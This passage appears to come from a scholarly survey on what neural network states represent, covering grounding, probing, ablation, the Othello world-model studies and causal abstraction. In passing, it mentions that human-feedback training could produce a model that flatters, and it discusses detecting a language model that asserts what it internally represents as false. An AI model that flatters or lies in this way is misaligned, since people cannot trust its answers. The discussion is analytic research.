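By the same reasoning, if engineers trained a network to reproduce a caretaker's daily notes of "wet" and "dry", its output would be about wet pavement and could be wrong under the tent. *D* is harder, because nobody marked any cases for it. Cappelen and Dever's proposal explains what SmartCredit's verdict means, but they leave internal states such as *D* for later work. When Lucie points to 13,483, a number in the middle of SmartCredit's calculation, and asks what it represents about her, the proposal does not yet provide an answer.

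Even for outputs, the history can fit more than one property. Suppose a programmer accidentally marks three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. SmartCredit might then represent "high risk" or "high risk, or one of A, B and C", which is the disjunction problem again. To decide between these, one could appeal to what the programmer intended or to what the marked cases have in common.

The scoring rule used in training may also matter. If SmartCredit gives a high-risk borrower a 0.001 chance of being high risk instead of 0.01, the penalty rises by less than 2% under the Brier score, which squares the errors, but by 50% under log loss, which uses logarithms. The rule therefore affects how training handles a group that SmartCredit often misjudges very confidently, such as bitcoin speculators. Perhaps it also affects whether SmartCredit's output means "high risk" or "bitcoin speculator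 or otherwise high risk".

To choose between interpretations, Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Suppose Alex believes he can read character in faces. He looks at Bea and ascribes three traits to her, all wrongly, but a stranger in New Zealand happens to have all three. If we always chose the interpretation that made most of Alex's beliefs true, he would be talking about the stranger. Williamson says we should instead choose the interpretation that gives Alex the most knowledge. On that interpretation he is talking about Bea, because he sees her and can therefore know things about her, such as that she is standing in front of him. For machines, Cappelen and Dever prefer to maximise the knowledge of the people who interpret them.

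The result then depends on how many speculators apply and whether the bank lends to them, so two banks could run the same program and both be right to interpret its output differently. This is odd if content is supposed to be a fact about the program, but less odd if, as Cappelen and Dever think, we ascribe content to machines in order to learn from them.

What a system does now can also differ from what its history suggests. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training. It might become better than doctors at finding cancer, settle on a medically sounder category that only partly overlaps with what we call cancer, or drift into tracking some pointless feature of blood chemistry. Its origin is the same in all three cases, and they say we can't determine when its outputs stop being about cancer by any simple application of Kripke's account.

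### Systems that have only text

In some early programs, the programmers supplied the referents. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, moved virtual blocks in response to typed commands, and its code determined which virtual object "block" referred to. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning independent of what programmers or users read into them, a question known as the *symbol grounding problem*.

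*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells Harnad's example of a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner can look up any string of symbols but finds only more symbols they don't understand. Harnad thought this problem could be solved and suggested combining symbols with neural networks.

Language models have a similar problem, even though they are neural networks. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. This makes the vectors less arbitrary than a name like `r123`, but the contexts are just more text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the *vector grounding problem*.

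Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry in 2020 with a story that Williams retells. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Its answers seem sensible. But when A writes about coconuts, the octopus has no way to connect the signal with coconuts, because it has never come across one. Bender and Koller used the story to argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. Williams adapts it to ask whether such a model's internal states can represent anything except text.

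The story is most persuasive if only causes and correlations can ground a representation. One could reply that the octopus's states correlate with the word "coconut", which correlates with coconuts. Williams mentions this reply but thinks it faces a serious problem, because people constantly talk about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional.

Externalists can give a better reply, since A's word has a history that leads back to coconuts whether or not one was nearby when A used it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, argues that the text a model receives also has a history that connects it with the world, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. If so, the octopus's words would refer in the same way as those of the man in the marketplace.

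The comparison is imperfect because it is unclear whether a language model has the kind of intention Kripke requires. He says that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a substitute for this intention in the model's training. But a telegraph transmits words that refer to things without itself representing those things, so even if a model's word "coconut" does refer to coconuts, this doesn't tell us which of its internal states, if any, represents them.

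Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They argue that the vector grounding problem is about referential grounding. They think the internal states of some language models have it, especially in models fine-tuned with human feedback, because this gives the models the right sort of causal history. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they also allow that a model can achieve it in limited domains without such feedback. In their view, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They do not claim that a model with grounded states understands anything.

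### Which correspondences does a language model exploit?

Williams asks whether a structural theory could also answer the octopus argument. Language models contain patterns that match patterns outside them. They place the vectors for "country", "town" and "city" close together. In a model from 2013, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' arrangements of colour words with a standard system for describing how colours look. The match was modest but statistically significant, even though the models had learned from text. Other researchers found directions in activation space along which historical events are ordered by date.

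None of this shows that the models represent colours or dates. Such a match may be a coincidence, or a by-product of people tending to use the words for similar colours in similar ways. A model could then rely entirely on the match between its activations and the use of colour words, and not on their match with the colours themselves.

A system exploits a correspondence, in the sense Williams takes from Shea, only if its processing is sensitive to the relations between its own states. If your neurons differed slightly in colour and their shades happened to follow some pattern in your surroundings, the shades would not represent that pattern, because nothing in your brain reacts to them. The system's success must also depend on how closely its internal pattern matches the one outside. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could by chance match the distances between asteroids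 in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to those internal distances, their match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

Some evidence suggests that language models meet the sensitivity condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" In certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activations and then answered "Warsaw". Without that step, it would have answered "Poland". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was about to answer "China", they could change the answer to "Beijing", and they could likewise change "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Often the method only made the right city more likely, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams suggests, somewhat speculatively, that a model may compute the step from "France" to "Paris" and then apply it to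 "Poland".

The condition about success is harder to apply, because it is unclear what counts as success for a language model. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard the news and nobody retrains the model. The answer "Warsaw" is now a failure if the model's task is to name capitals, but it is still a success if the task is to predict what people write next.

Williams decides between the tasks by looking at how engineers trained the model, just as Shea looks at what sustained the frog's habit. In pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights according to the piece that actually comes next. The adjustment doesn't depend on whether the predicted text is true. Pre-training therefore disposes the model to write probable text, which is often true only because people often write what is true.

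In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers compare pairs of a model's answers, engineers train a second network to predict the reviewers' preferences, and this network's scores guide further training of the model. If reviewers mark answers down *because* they are false, the falsehood of those answers helps to shape the model. Williams concludes that giving true answers can then be one of the model's tasks.

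This conclusion depends on the reviewers. If they hadn't heard about Kraków, they would go on rewarding "Warsaw", and if they liked flattery, training would produce flattery. Such cases don't refute Williams, whose argument only requires that reviewers often rewarded answers because they were true, just as snapping often helped frogs survive because it got them food. But how often this happened depends on who the reviewers were and what they knew, which one can't find out from the model.

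Next-word prediction might also tie a model's internal state to the world. Suppose a text suggests that its author is bad at geography. To continue it, a model might start from the real capitals and predict which ones such an author would get wrong. It would then succeed at predicting text partly because something inside it matched the world. But it might instead rely on which words tend to occur together and never represent a capital. So knowing a model's task isn't enough to tell us which correspondence it exploits.

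Williams proposes an experiment to compare a layer's correspondence with real capitals and its correspondence with word use. The two should differ in places, since "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers could alter the layer to fit the real capitals more closely, separately alter it to fit word use more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Better performance would mean better text predictions for a model with only pre-training, and more true answers for one that has also had human feedback.

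Chen and colleagues did something similar with locations in 2023. When they moved two models' activations away from the values that went with a city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activations closer to those values helped only a little. Williams objects that both models had only been pre-trained, so Chen and colleagues should have scored their answers on how probable they were instead of how true. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the match with word use, which might have mattered more. Williams therefore argues that a text-only model could represent the world, not that anyone has shown that one does.

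### When models agree with one another

Some researchers hope to learn what models represent by comparing them. Huh and colleagues checked whether two models agreed on how similar the two inputs in a pair were. Models agreed more as they grew larger and did better on standard tests, even when one processed images and the other text. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge because they all approximate a single underlying reality.

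Landau and Keren answer that agreement alone cannot establish what any model represents. Two copies of the pavement network would agree perfectly whether *D* represents rain or wet pavement. The agreement may also be partly an artefact of model size. Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues, who proved in 2026 that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. After they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, although models still agreed on some local structure.

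Landau and Keren want researchers to find the states that carry content, explain how these contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace which parts of the model use them, rather than compare models in the abstract. They recommend finding those parts through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's components produce its behaviour. Cappelen and Dever, by contrast, think it is a mistake to look for content in the calculations. Both views can be partly right. SmartCredit's history explains why its output is about risk, but researchers still have to look inside the system to find out which states its later layers use, and for what.

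Landau and Keren present teleosemantics as one promising option but don't defend it at length or work out the content of any particular state. Williams is more specific about what to measure, but both papers rely on Shea's idea that learning can supply functions.

### Representations without reference

The theories so far all assume that *D* has some correct content for us to find. Pesonen rejects that assumption in a preprint on human thought, which bases its view of representation on the models that scientists build. You can use a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show the relative positions of the Lithuanian cities of Vilnius, Kaunas and Klaipėda. The pepper mill represents Kaunas for as long as you use it that way, and it makes no sense to ask whether it *really* does. But studying the pepper mill won't teach you anything new about Kaunas.

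Scientific models are more informative, but Pesonen thinks they also depend on their users. Physicists developed the Ising model to study magnets, and social scientists have since used it to study how opinions form. Its mathematics doesn't determine which of these it is about. Many good models, like the ideal gas law, are also literally false. A more accurate model can be worse for explaining something to another person.

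Pesonen therefore proposes *model-based pragmatic inferentialism*. On this view, a model represents something if it lets a user draw useful inferences about that thing. The model is judged by its adequacy for a particular purpose, not by whether it is true or refers correctly. Its parts have no interpretation until someone puts them together and uses the whole.

If we extend this account to the pavement network, we no longer need to ask what *D* really represents in the tent case. On that morning, *D* is adequate for deciding about the lawn but inadequate for forecasting whether people will slip. The lawn example was awkward for teleosemantics because one state had two consumers, but that is an ordinary case on this account.

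Pesonen has more difficulty explaining mistakes. Pesonen says that people make mistakes when they choose or build the wrong mental model, and that the brain detects these mistakes when its predictions conflict with what it observes. But if nobody walks on the pavement that morning, no observation will conflict with the forecast, and we would still want to call the forecast wrong. Pesonen accepts that this kind of error detection compares a model's predictions with observations, not with reality itself. Pesonen also says that a direct match with reality is not guaranteed or perhaps even sought, which may not be enough for an engineer responsible for the pavement.

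Interpreting a state would then mean finding out which inferences it supports, for whom and under what conditions. Williams and colleagues defend a similar view of how to divide a network into parts. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into simpler features. Depending on the settings, these produce a few coarse features or many fine ones, and some researchers conclude that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no single true division, and that researchers should judge each division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network for the purpose at hand. Unlike Pesonen, they still want a theory of what the parts represent.

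Instead of labeling *D* "wet pavement", an engineer who followed Pesonen might write "use for slip forecasts only while the pavement is open to the sky". This is more useful than most labels, since anyone can test it and it would have warned her about the tent. It is less clear how she would look for lies. Researchers who try to detect lying in language models look for an internal state that represents a statement as false while the model asserts it. To do that, they need to know what the state represents about the world, and a list of its uses may not tell them. Pesonen could answer that the state supports correct inferences and the assertion doesn't. But someone has to compare those inferences with the world to know which are correct, so this answer still depends on truth.

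## How can one test whether a network represents an outside fact?

The theories of content disagree about whether *D* represents wet pavement, but most of them would accept some of the same evidence. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes experiments that could supply it. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the network's inputs if it meets three criteria:

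- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations for a particular input can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation. They don't specify what makes a representation's content determinate, and she sets the grounding problem aside by stipulating the network's task.

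One of her examples concerns BERT, a language model from 2018. Suppose BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this explanation, we need to know whether BERT represents parts of speech at all, and whether it represented "waltzes" as a verb here.

### Reading a property off the activations

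To test whether a layer of BERT carries information about parts of speech, a researcher takes sentences in which people have marked each word's part of speech, runs them through BERT and records the layer's activations. She uses some of the sentences to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the part of speech from the activations, and tests the probe on the rest. If its average error on the new sentences is low enough, the layer carries the information.

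Information theory makes this exact. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activations, the information that *h* carries about *Z* is

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*),

where H(*Z*) measures our uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(*Z* | *h*) measures the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. In the cloudy-weather version of the pavement example, the pavement is wet on 60.3% of days, so our uncertainty is 0.969 bits, nearly that of a coin toss. If we know *D*, 0.314 bits remain, because the pavement stays dry on one in ten of the days when *D* is 1. *D* therefore carries 0.655 bits about wet pavement.

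However, the readings for rain and the sprinkler carry exactly the same 0.655 bits before the network processes them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows more generally that a network can't add information about a property to its input and that, under a mild assumption, BERT's activations hold as much information about parts of speech as the original sentence. A powerful enough probe could therefore compute the parts of speech itself, so its success would show only that BERT had preserved the words.

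In one of several controls for probing experiments, Hewitt and Liang give each word an arbitrary label in place of its real part of speech and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels follow no pattern, the probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which. A score of 97% on the real parts of speech would be weak evidence that the network represents them if the probe also scored 95% on the arbitrary labels. Scores of 94% and 50% would be much stronger evidence.

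Another control, used in *Conditional probing* (2021), is to measure how much usable information a layer adds to a simpler baseline. In the pavement network, we could train one probe on the rain and sprinkler readings and another on those readings together with *D*. If the probes can compute any function of their inputs, *D* adds nothing. If they can only take weighted sums, *D* helps, because no weighted sum of the two readings gives 0 on days with neither rain nor sprinkler and the same higher number on all other days. In that case, the network has put the information into a form the probe can use more easily.

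A network may not use information even when it carries it in a convenient form. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between carrying information, carrying information that is useful for a goal, carrying it in a usable format, and using it. The signals leaving your retina contain enough information to identify a cat, but extracting it takes a lot more processing. Information can also be useful and easy to extract yet have no effect on behaviour. Suppose we add an activation to the pavement network that is 1 on cloudy days and 0 on clear ones, and give it an outgoing weight of zero. A probe could detect clouds perfectly from this activation, but deleting it wouldn't change any forecasts.

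An engineer could still use such an activation by connecting it to a second program that opens the awnings, just as companies adapt a network trained for one job to another. But she couldn't cite it to explain the forecasts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports that researchers built a rich catalogue of what probes can find in activations between 2016 and 2019, and that the field still has to be careful about what it concludes from the presence of information.

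How much a successful probe shows also depends on one's theory of content. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if representing something only requires carrying information about it, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. On most other theories, one also needs evidence that the network uses that information.

### Removing the information

Harding's test for use is to reduce the information about one property in the activations, leave them otherwise unchanged, and see whether the network does its task worse. In the pavement network, we could replace *D* with its average, 0.67. The forecast would then be 0.48 every day, the overall frequency of slippery days. The network could no longer distinguish one day from another, as we would expect if it had been relying on *D*.

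Nobody knows how the later layers of a large network use the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An intervention counts as removing the information only if it makes the output of *every* plausible probe for the property less certain. In practice, this means training several probes and checking them all. The outputs of probes for other properties should stay about the same. Without this second check, we might think we had removed the information about whether a noun is singular when we had scrambled the structure of the sentence.

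Harding also requires that performance drop in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should be near 50%. If the model instead switches to "was" with 99% and "were" with 1%, it may do worse at its task, but it can still distinguish singular from plural.

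Existing methods satisfy these conditions only partly. One method trains a linear probe, removes the direction that the probe relies on, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Nonlinear probes can sometimes still recover the property, and the removal may damage other properties that share those directions. Another method replaces the activations for one sentence with those for a sentence that differs only in the property of interest. Researchers call this activation patching. It works well for simple pairs of sentences, but it assumes that the network represented the second sentence correctly, which is part of what we want to find out. (Comparing the effects of many such changes with those that a proposed algorithm predicts leads to the formal theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply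 to questions like these.)

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, show that a network can do well on some tests of whether it represents a fact but not on a test of whether it uses that representation. They made images of 18 invented classes, such as "dax" and "blick", by combining three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of outline. The outside facts were visible features of the images, such as whether the shapes formed a ring. They tested five image networks, using 1,000 training images per class.

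When Lovering and Pavlick changed one feature of an image and kept everything else the same, the networks responded to the change. Probes could recognise a feature across different classes, and the researchers could remove one feature from the activations while leaving the others readable. Removing a feature should also have reduced the networks to guessing wherever the class depended on it, but it didn't. Either the networks didn't use the features that the probes found, or the method left enough of the information behind for them to keep using it. Lovering and Pavlick treat the question as open, because their method removes only linear information and they report results after removing a single direction.

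### Correcting a mistake

Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the activations. In the "waltzes" example, the researcher would alter BERT's activations until the probes classified "waltzes" as a noun, again without changing their other outputs. If BERT then gave a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, that would support the explanation that it had represented the noun as a verb. If the probability stayed the same, the researcher would need another explanation.

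Considering the task also helps with the disjunction problem. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds in the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces. Its activity correctly represents "face or socket" if we consider only the information it carries, but if the task is to recognise other people, it misrepresents the socket as a face.

Baker and colleagues also distinguish misrepresentation from misuse. If you put on prism glasses that shift your view to one side, you will reach past your cup at first. Your visual system still has plenty of information about where the cup is, but the steps that turn this information into a movement no longer suit it. Similarly, when a network makes an error, a researcher should consider whether an internal state is wrong or a later layer misuses a correct one.

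When the tent is up, the pavement is dry, but *D* is 1 and the forecast is 0.72. Setting *D* to 0 lowers the forecast to 0, which is right, so the pavement network passes the correction test. That looks like evidence that *D* had misrepresented the pavement as wet. But Harding also requires the correction to leave other properties alone, and here it can't. A probe for "wet pavement" and a probe for "rain or sprinkler" both read *D*, so correcting one makes the other wrong. Harding says that when two properties can't be separated in this way, it may be genuinely indeterminate which of them the activations represent. Her tests therefore can't settle which of the conflicting readings of *D* that the theories of content give is right.

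*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to including misrepresentation among the criteria. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure, so we don't need the possibility of error to tell whether something is a representation. It also objects that Harding's verdicts are less general because they hold only relative to a task. The lawn example from the previous section supports Harding on this second point, since two programs used *D* but relied on different facts. One can accept the first objection and still want to test for misrepresentation, because engineers often study a network's states to find out why it failed.

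### Do single units stand for human concepts?

Researchers have often claimed that individual units in image networks stand for concepts such as "wheel" or "grass". Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, tests these claims against two criteria similar to Harding's criteria of information and use. Under these criteria, a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

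His main target is network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. They took images in which people had outlined the regions showing, say, an airplane, and found where each unit was most active. They scored the unit by dividing the area where its active region overlapped the outlined one by the total area the two regions covered. They counted a unit as a match if it scored above 4%, and the best examples they showed scored only 30%.

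These scores are slightly better than they sound. If a person outlines 100 pixels and the unit is active on 100 pixels, a score of 30% means that the two sets share about 46 pixels. But a score of 4% means that they share only about eight, which is a poor basis for calling the unit an airplane detector. Even in ResNet, the network that Bau and colleagues found most interpretable, only a small fraction of the units passed the 4% threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts had a matching unit, though up to 37 units matched "airplane".

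The evidence that the network uses these units is also weak. In a follow-up study, removing units lowered performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference to how well ResNet detects airplanes. That doesn't necessarily follow, because if units duplicate one another, the network could do without any one of them but still need some of them. We shouldn't call any of these units an airplane detector until someone has tested this by removing all 37.

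The most natural reply is that people have been looking for concepts in single units when networks spread them over many. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed how a network could do this, with each unit contributing to several concepts. Williams and colleagues report that many researchers now suspect that networks store features as almost perpendicular directions in activation space. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of such directions. If these researchers are right, we would expect any one unit to match a concept poorly and matter fairly little by itself, which is what the studies of single units found.

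Other experiments that Freiesleben discusses fit this reply. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks while discouraging units from specialising in particular classes, which sometimes improved performance. Kim and colleagues looked for a direction that separated activations for images showing a concept from activations for images without it. They then moved other activations along that direction to see whether the predictions changed. They found that one network relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women.

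Freiesleben accepts that networks learn some human concepts, along with others that people don't use, so his argument is against single units rather than directions. But directions have to pass the same tests. If basketballs are the only orange things in a set of images, and all of them are orange, the direction labeled "basketball" may just as well represent "orange". Researchers would need images of orange things that aren't basketballs to tell the difference.

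### A board that the network never sees

The best-known success for directions involves the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict the next move in randomly generated games from a list of the squares played so far. The model was given no board or rules, but almost all the moves it predicted were legal.

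The outside fact in this experiment is which disc, if any, lies on each square. Linear probes trained on the activations got about 20% of squares wrong even in the best layer. Probes that were themselves small neural networks got only 1.7% wrong. As a control, Li and colleagues trained these more powerful probes on a copy of the network with random weights, and they got about a quarter of the squares wrong. Training the network had therefore made the board readable from its activations, and the probes hadn't simply worked it out from the moves.

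Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the information the probe detects. They changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's next moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged about 2.7 errors by this measure before the change and about 0.1 afterwards. This worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game, so the network can't have memorised what to do on them.

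The edits also deliberately gave the network a false board. The actual list of moves still led to the original position, but the network chose moves that suited the false one. Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires that such a mismatch be possible.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. Li and colleagues had trained them to detect whether a disc was black or white, but the network, which has to predict moves for both sides in turn, distinguished the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "theirs" on white's, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse itself after every move. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the probes were right on more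 than 99% of squares in the later layers. They could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a vector to the activations.

The first linear probes had therefore failed because of the researchers' labels, even though the network did represent the board in a simple form. Any negative probe result could have the same cause. The positive result is strong, but it concerns a world that the text completely determines. Anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the board from the list of moves, and no further fact about the game could make that list wrong.

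### Places that a model knows only from text

Some studies of language models also concern situations that exist only in a text. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) trains probes to determine whether a statement such as "the chest is empty" is true, false or undecided after a few sentences of a story. If the story says that somebody took the key out of the chest, that is true in the story. Correct answers from the probe show that the model keeps track of what the story describes, but they don't show that it represents a fact about an actual chest, because there isn't one.

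The same is true of several recent studies of space. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a three-dimensional subspace of a model's activations that appears to encode objects' relative positions. To test whether the model uses this subspace, the researchers added vectors for directions such as "right" to the activations at the last position in the text and checked whether the model's answers changed to match. They tried 100 examples for each of six spatial relations and their opposites. For "above", the answer changed as intended in all 100 cases (95% confidence interval: 96.3% to 100%).

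*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports more mixed results. Its linear probes recovered spatial variables from the middle layers, but their highest R² was between 0.37 and 0.40. R² is the share of the variation that a probe accounts for, so at 0.40 the probe's typical error is still 77% of the error from always guessing the average. Patching activations in the middle layers reliably shifted the models' answers towards a different spatial path. Even so, the study concludes that the spatial information is fragmented, doesn't last, and is only weakly connected to the models' decisions.

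These results are compatible because steering shows that later layers can respond to a change in the activations, but not how much they normally rely on that information. Measuring that requires removing the information from ordinary inputs. The way the task is presented also matters. *From Text to Space* (2025) presented LLaMA-3 models with an agent and a goal on a grid, described as coordinates, as a text layout that preserved the grid's shape, or as prose. If the same direction represents the goal's position in all three formats, it is more likely to track the position than the characters in the text.

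A real place's location doesn't depend on what anyone writes about it, so it can serve as an outside fact to test for. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict their latitude and longitude. For places around the world, the probes reached an R² of about 0.91 on the largest model. Other probes predicted when historical figures died and when works of art came out. When they left whole countries out of the probes' training, the probes were less accurate for those countries but still better than chance. The probes may therefore have learned some of the information about where places are on our maps from their training rather than from the models.

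These probes provide evidence that a network contains information, but not that it uses it. Chen and colleagues' experiment from the previous section tested for use, but moving a city's activations closer to its true coordinates hardly improved the models' performance. According to Williams, they conjecture that the models were already nearly as good at the task as they could be, so more accurate activations could add little. Harding's correction test suggests checking this by correcting the activations only for cities that a model had put in the wrong country. If that fixed the answers, it would be evidence that the model had represented those cities in the wrong place.

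These experiments compare a model with something outside the text, since the coordinates come from measurements of the Earth. But, as with the colour words, the activations might match the Earth only because they match what people write.

To separate a match with the world from a match with the texts, researchers could look for places that most texts get wrong. Suppose that nearly every website puts a certain village in the wrong valley. If the model's activations for the village also point to that valley, we know that they follow the texts, but they may still be about the village. A geographer who had read only those websites would make the same mistake, and we would say she had a false belief about the village rather than a true one about the websites. The experiment would show where the activations came from, but not whether the model succeeds because they match the world or because they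 match the texts.

### Good predictions without a coherent map

A probe can find many correct facts in a network that doesn't combine them into a coherent whole. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test for coherence without looking at the activations. They use domains in which each sequence of steps leads to one state, as directions through a city lead to one street corner. If two routes end at the same corner, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different corners, it should allow at least one continuation after one route but not the other.

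Suppose the routes "north, east" and "east, north" lead to the same corner, and the only legal move from there is north. A network might correctly predict "north" after both routes, but then allow a turn to the west only after the first. It would have treated one corner as two, and we would miss this if we only checked whether its next move was legal.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The outside fact was the city's street plan, which appeared in the training data only as sequences of turns. Almost all the turns the networks proposed were legal, but they did badly on the tests of coherence. When the researchers reconstructed the map that would make sense of one network's directions, it contained many streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others. Forcing a detour at 1% of turns reduced the share of valid journeys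 from nearly all to about two thirds for a network trained on shortest routes. A network trained on random routes handled detours much better, presumably because its training data included journeys that continued after odd turns.

The same tests gave mixed results for Othello. A network trained on random games did almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games did badly, even though nearly all of its moves were legal. Experts reach only a small share of the possible positions, so a network can imitate them without learning the full rules. The successful probes on the random-game network therefore don't show that every network that plays legal moves represents the board.

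In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examine what a network relies on when it learns a new task. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have learned this easily, but its predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems. Similarly, when Othello networks learned new tasks, they tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves.

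This is consistent with the experiments that edited the board representation. The board can be present in the activations and guide the next move, while further training relies on something simpler, such as the list of legal moves. So an engineer reusing the network can't assume that it will use its representation of the board in a new task.

The New York result can also be read in two ways. The network may have represented the city falsely, with streets that don't exist, or it may have had no map and relied on habits that only look like a bad map from outside. Harding's distinction between misrepresenting a property and not representing it at all applies here, and testing outputs can't show which happened. Researchers would have to find an internal state that corresponds to one of the nonexistent streets, edit that state to remove the street, and check whether the network stops routing taxis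 down it.

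## Does finding a mapping between a network and an algorithm prove anything?

The tests in the previous section each concern one property, such as which disc lies on a square of an Othello board. Some researchers make the larger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, with each step corresponding to something in the network's activations. If they are right, we can use the algorithm to explain what those activations do.

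Matching outputs can't prove that a network implements a particular algorithm. The auditor's postcode rule agreed with the bank's model on about 95 applicants out of 100, but the two responded differently when someone changed a postcode. A convincing mapping also has to predict what happens when researchers intervene, whether on the network's inputs or inside it.

### Causal abstraction

The formal version of this requirement is *causal abstraction*. In slightly simplified notation, Geiger and colleagues define it by the equation

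τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*)).

*L* is the low-level system, here the network, and *H* is the high-level algorithm. An intervention *i* changes the network, for instance by setting two units to 0. "Run" carries out the calculation and returns the values of all the variables. The alignment map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates *i* into an intervention on the algorithm.

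We can therefore intervene on the network, run it and translate the result (left), or translate the intervention and run the algorithm (right). The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both methods give the same result for every intervention that ω covers.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of images and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. Two squares, then two smiling faces, get a "yes". A square and a diamond, then a smile and a frown, also get a "yes". Two squares, then a smile and a frown, get a "no". Humans and chimpanzees can do this, while pigeons have not shown that they can, and some psychologists doubted that neural networks could learn to do it in general.

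The obvious algorithm sets *B*₁ to 1 if the first pair matches and to 0 if not, sets *B*₂ in the same way for the second pair, and outputs "yes" if *B*₁ = *B*₂.

The network has four inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄, which are each 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has four units:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)
- *h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

Let *p* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, which is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, and let *q* = *h*₃ + *h*₄, which does the same for the second pair. The next layer computes max(0, *p* − *q*), max(0, *q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output adds these four numbers with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, and replaces a negative total with 0. An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". (The network is a smaller version of one in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory in full.)

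For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the next layer is (0, 1, 0, 1) and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or "no".

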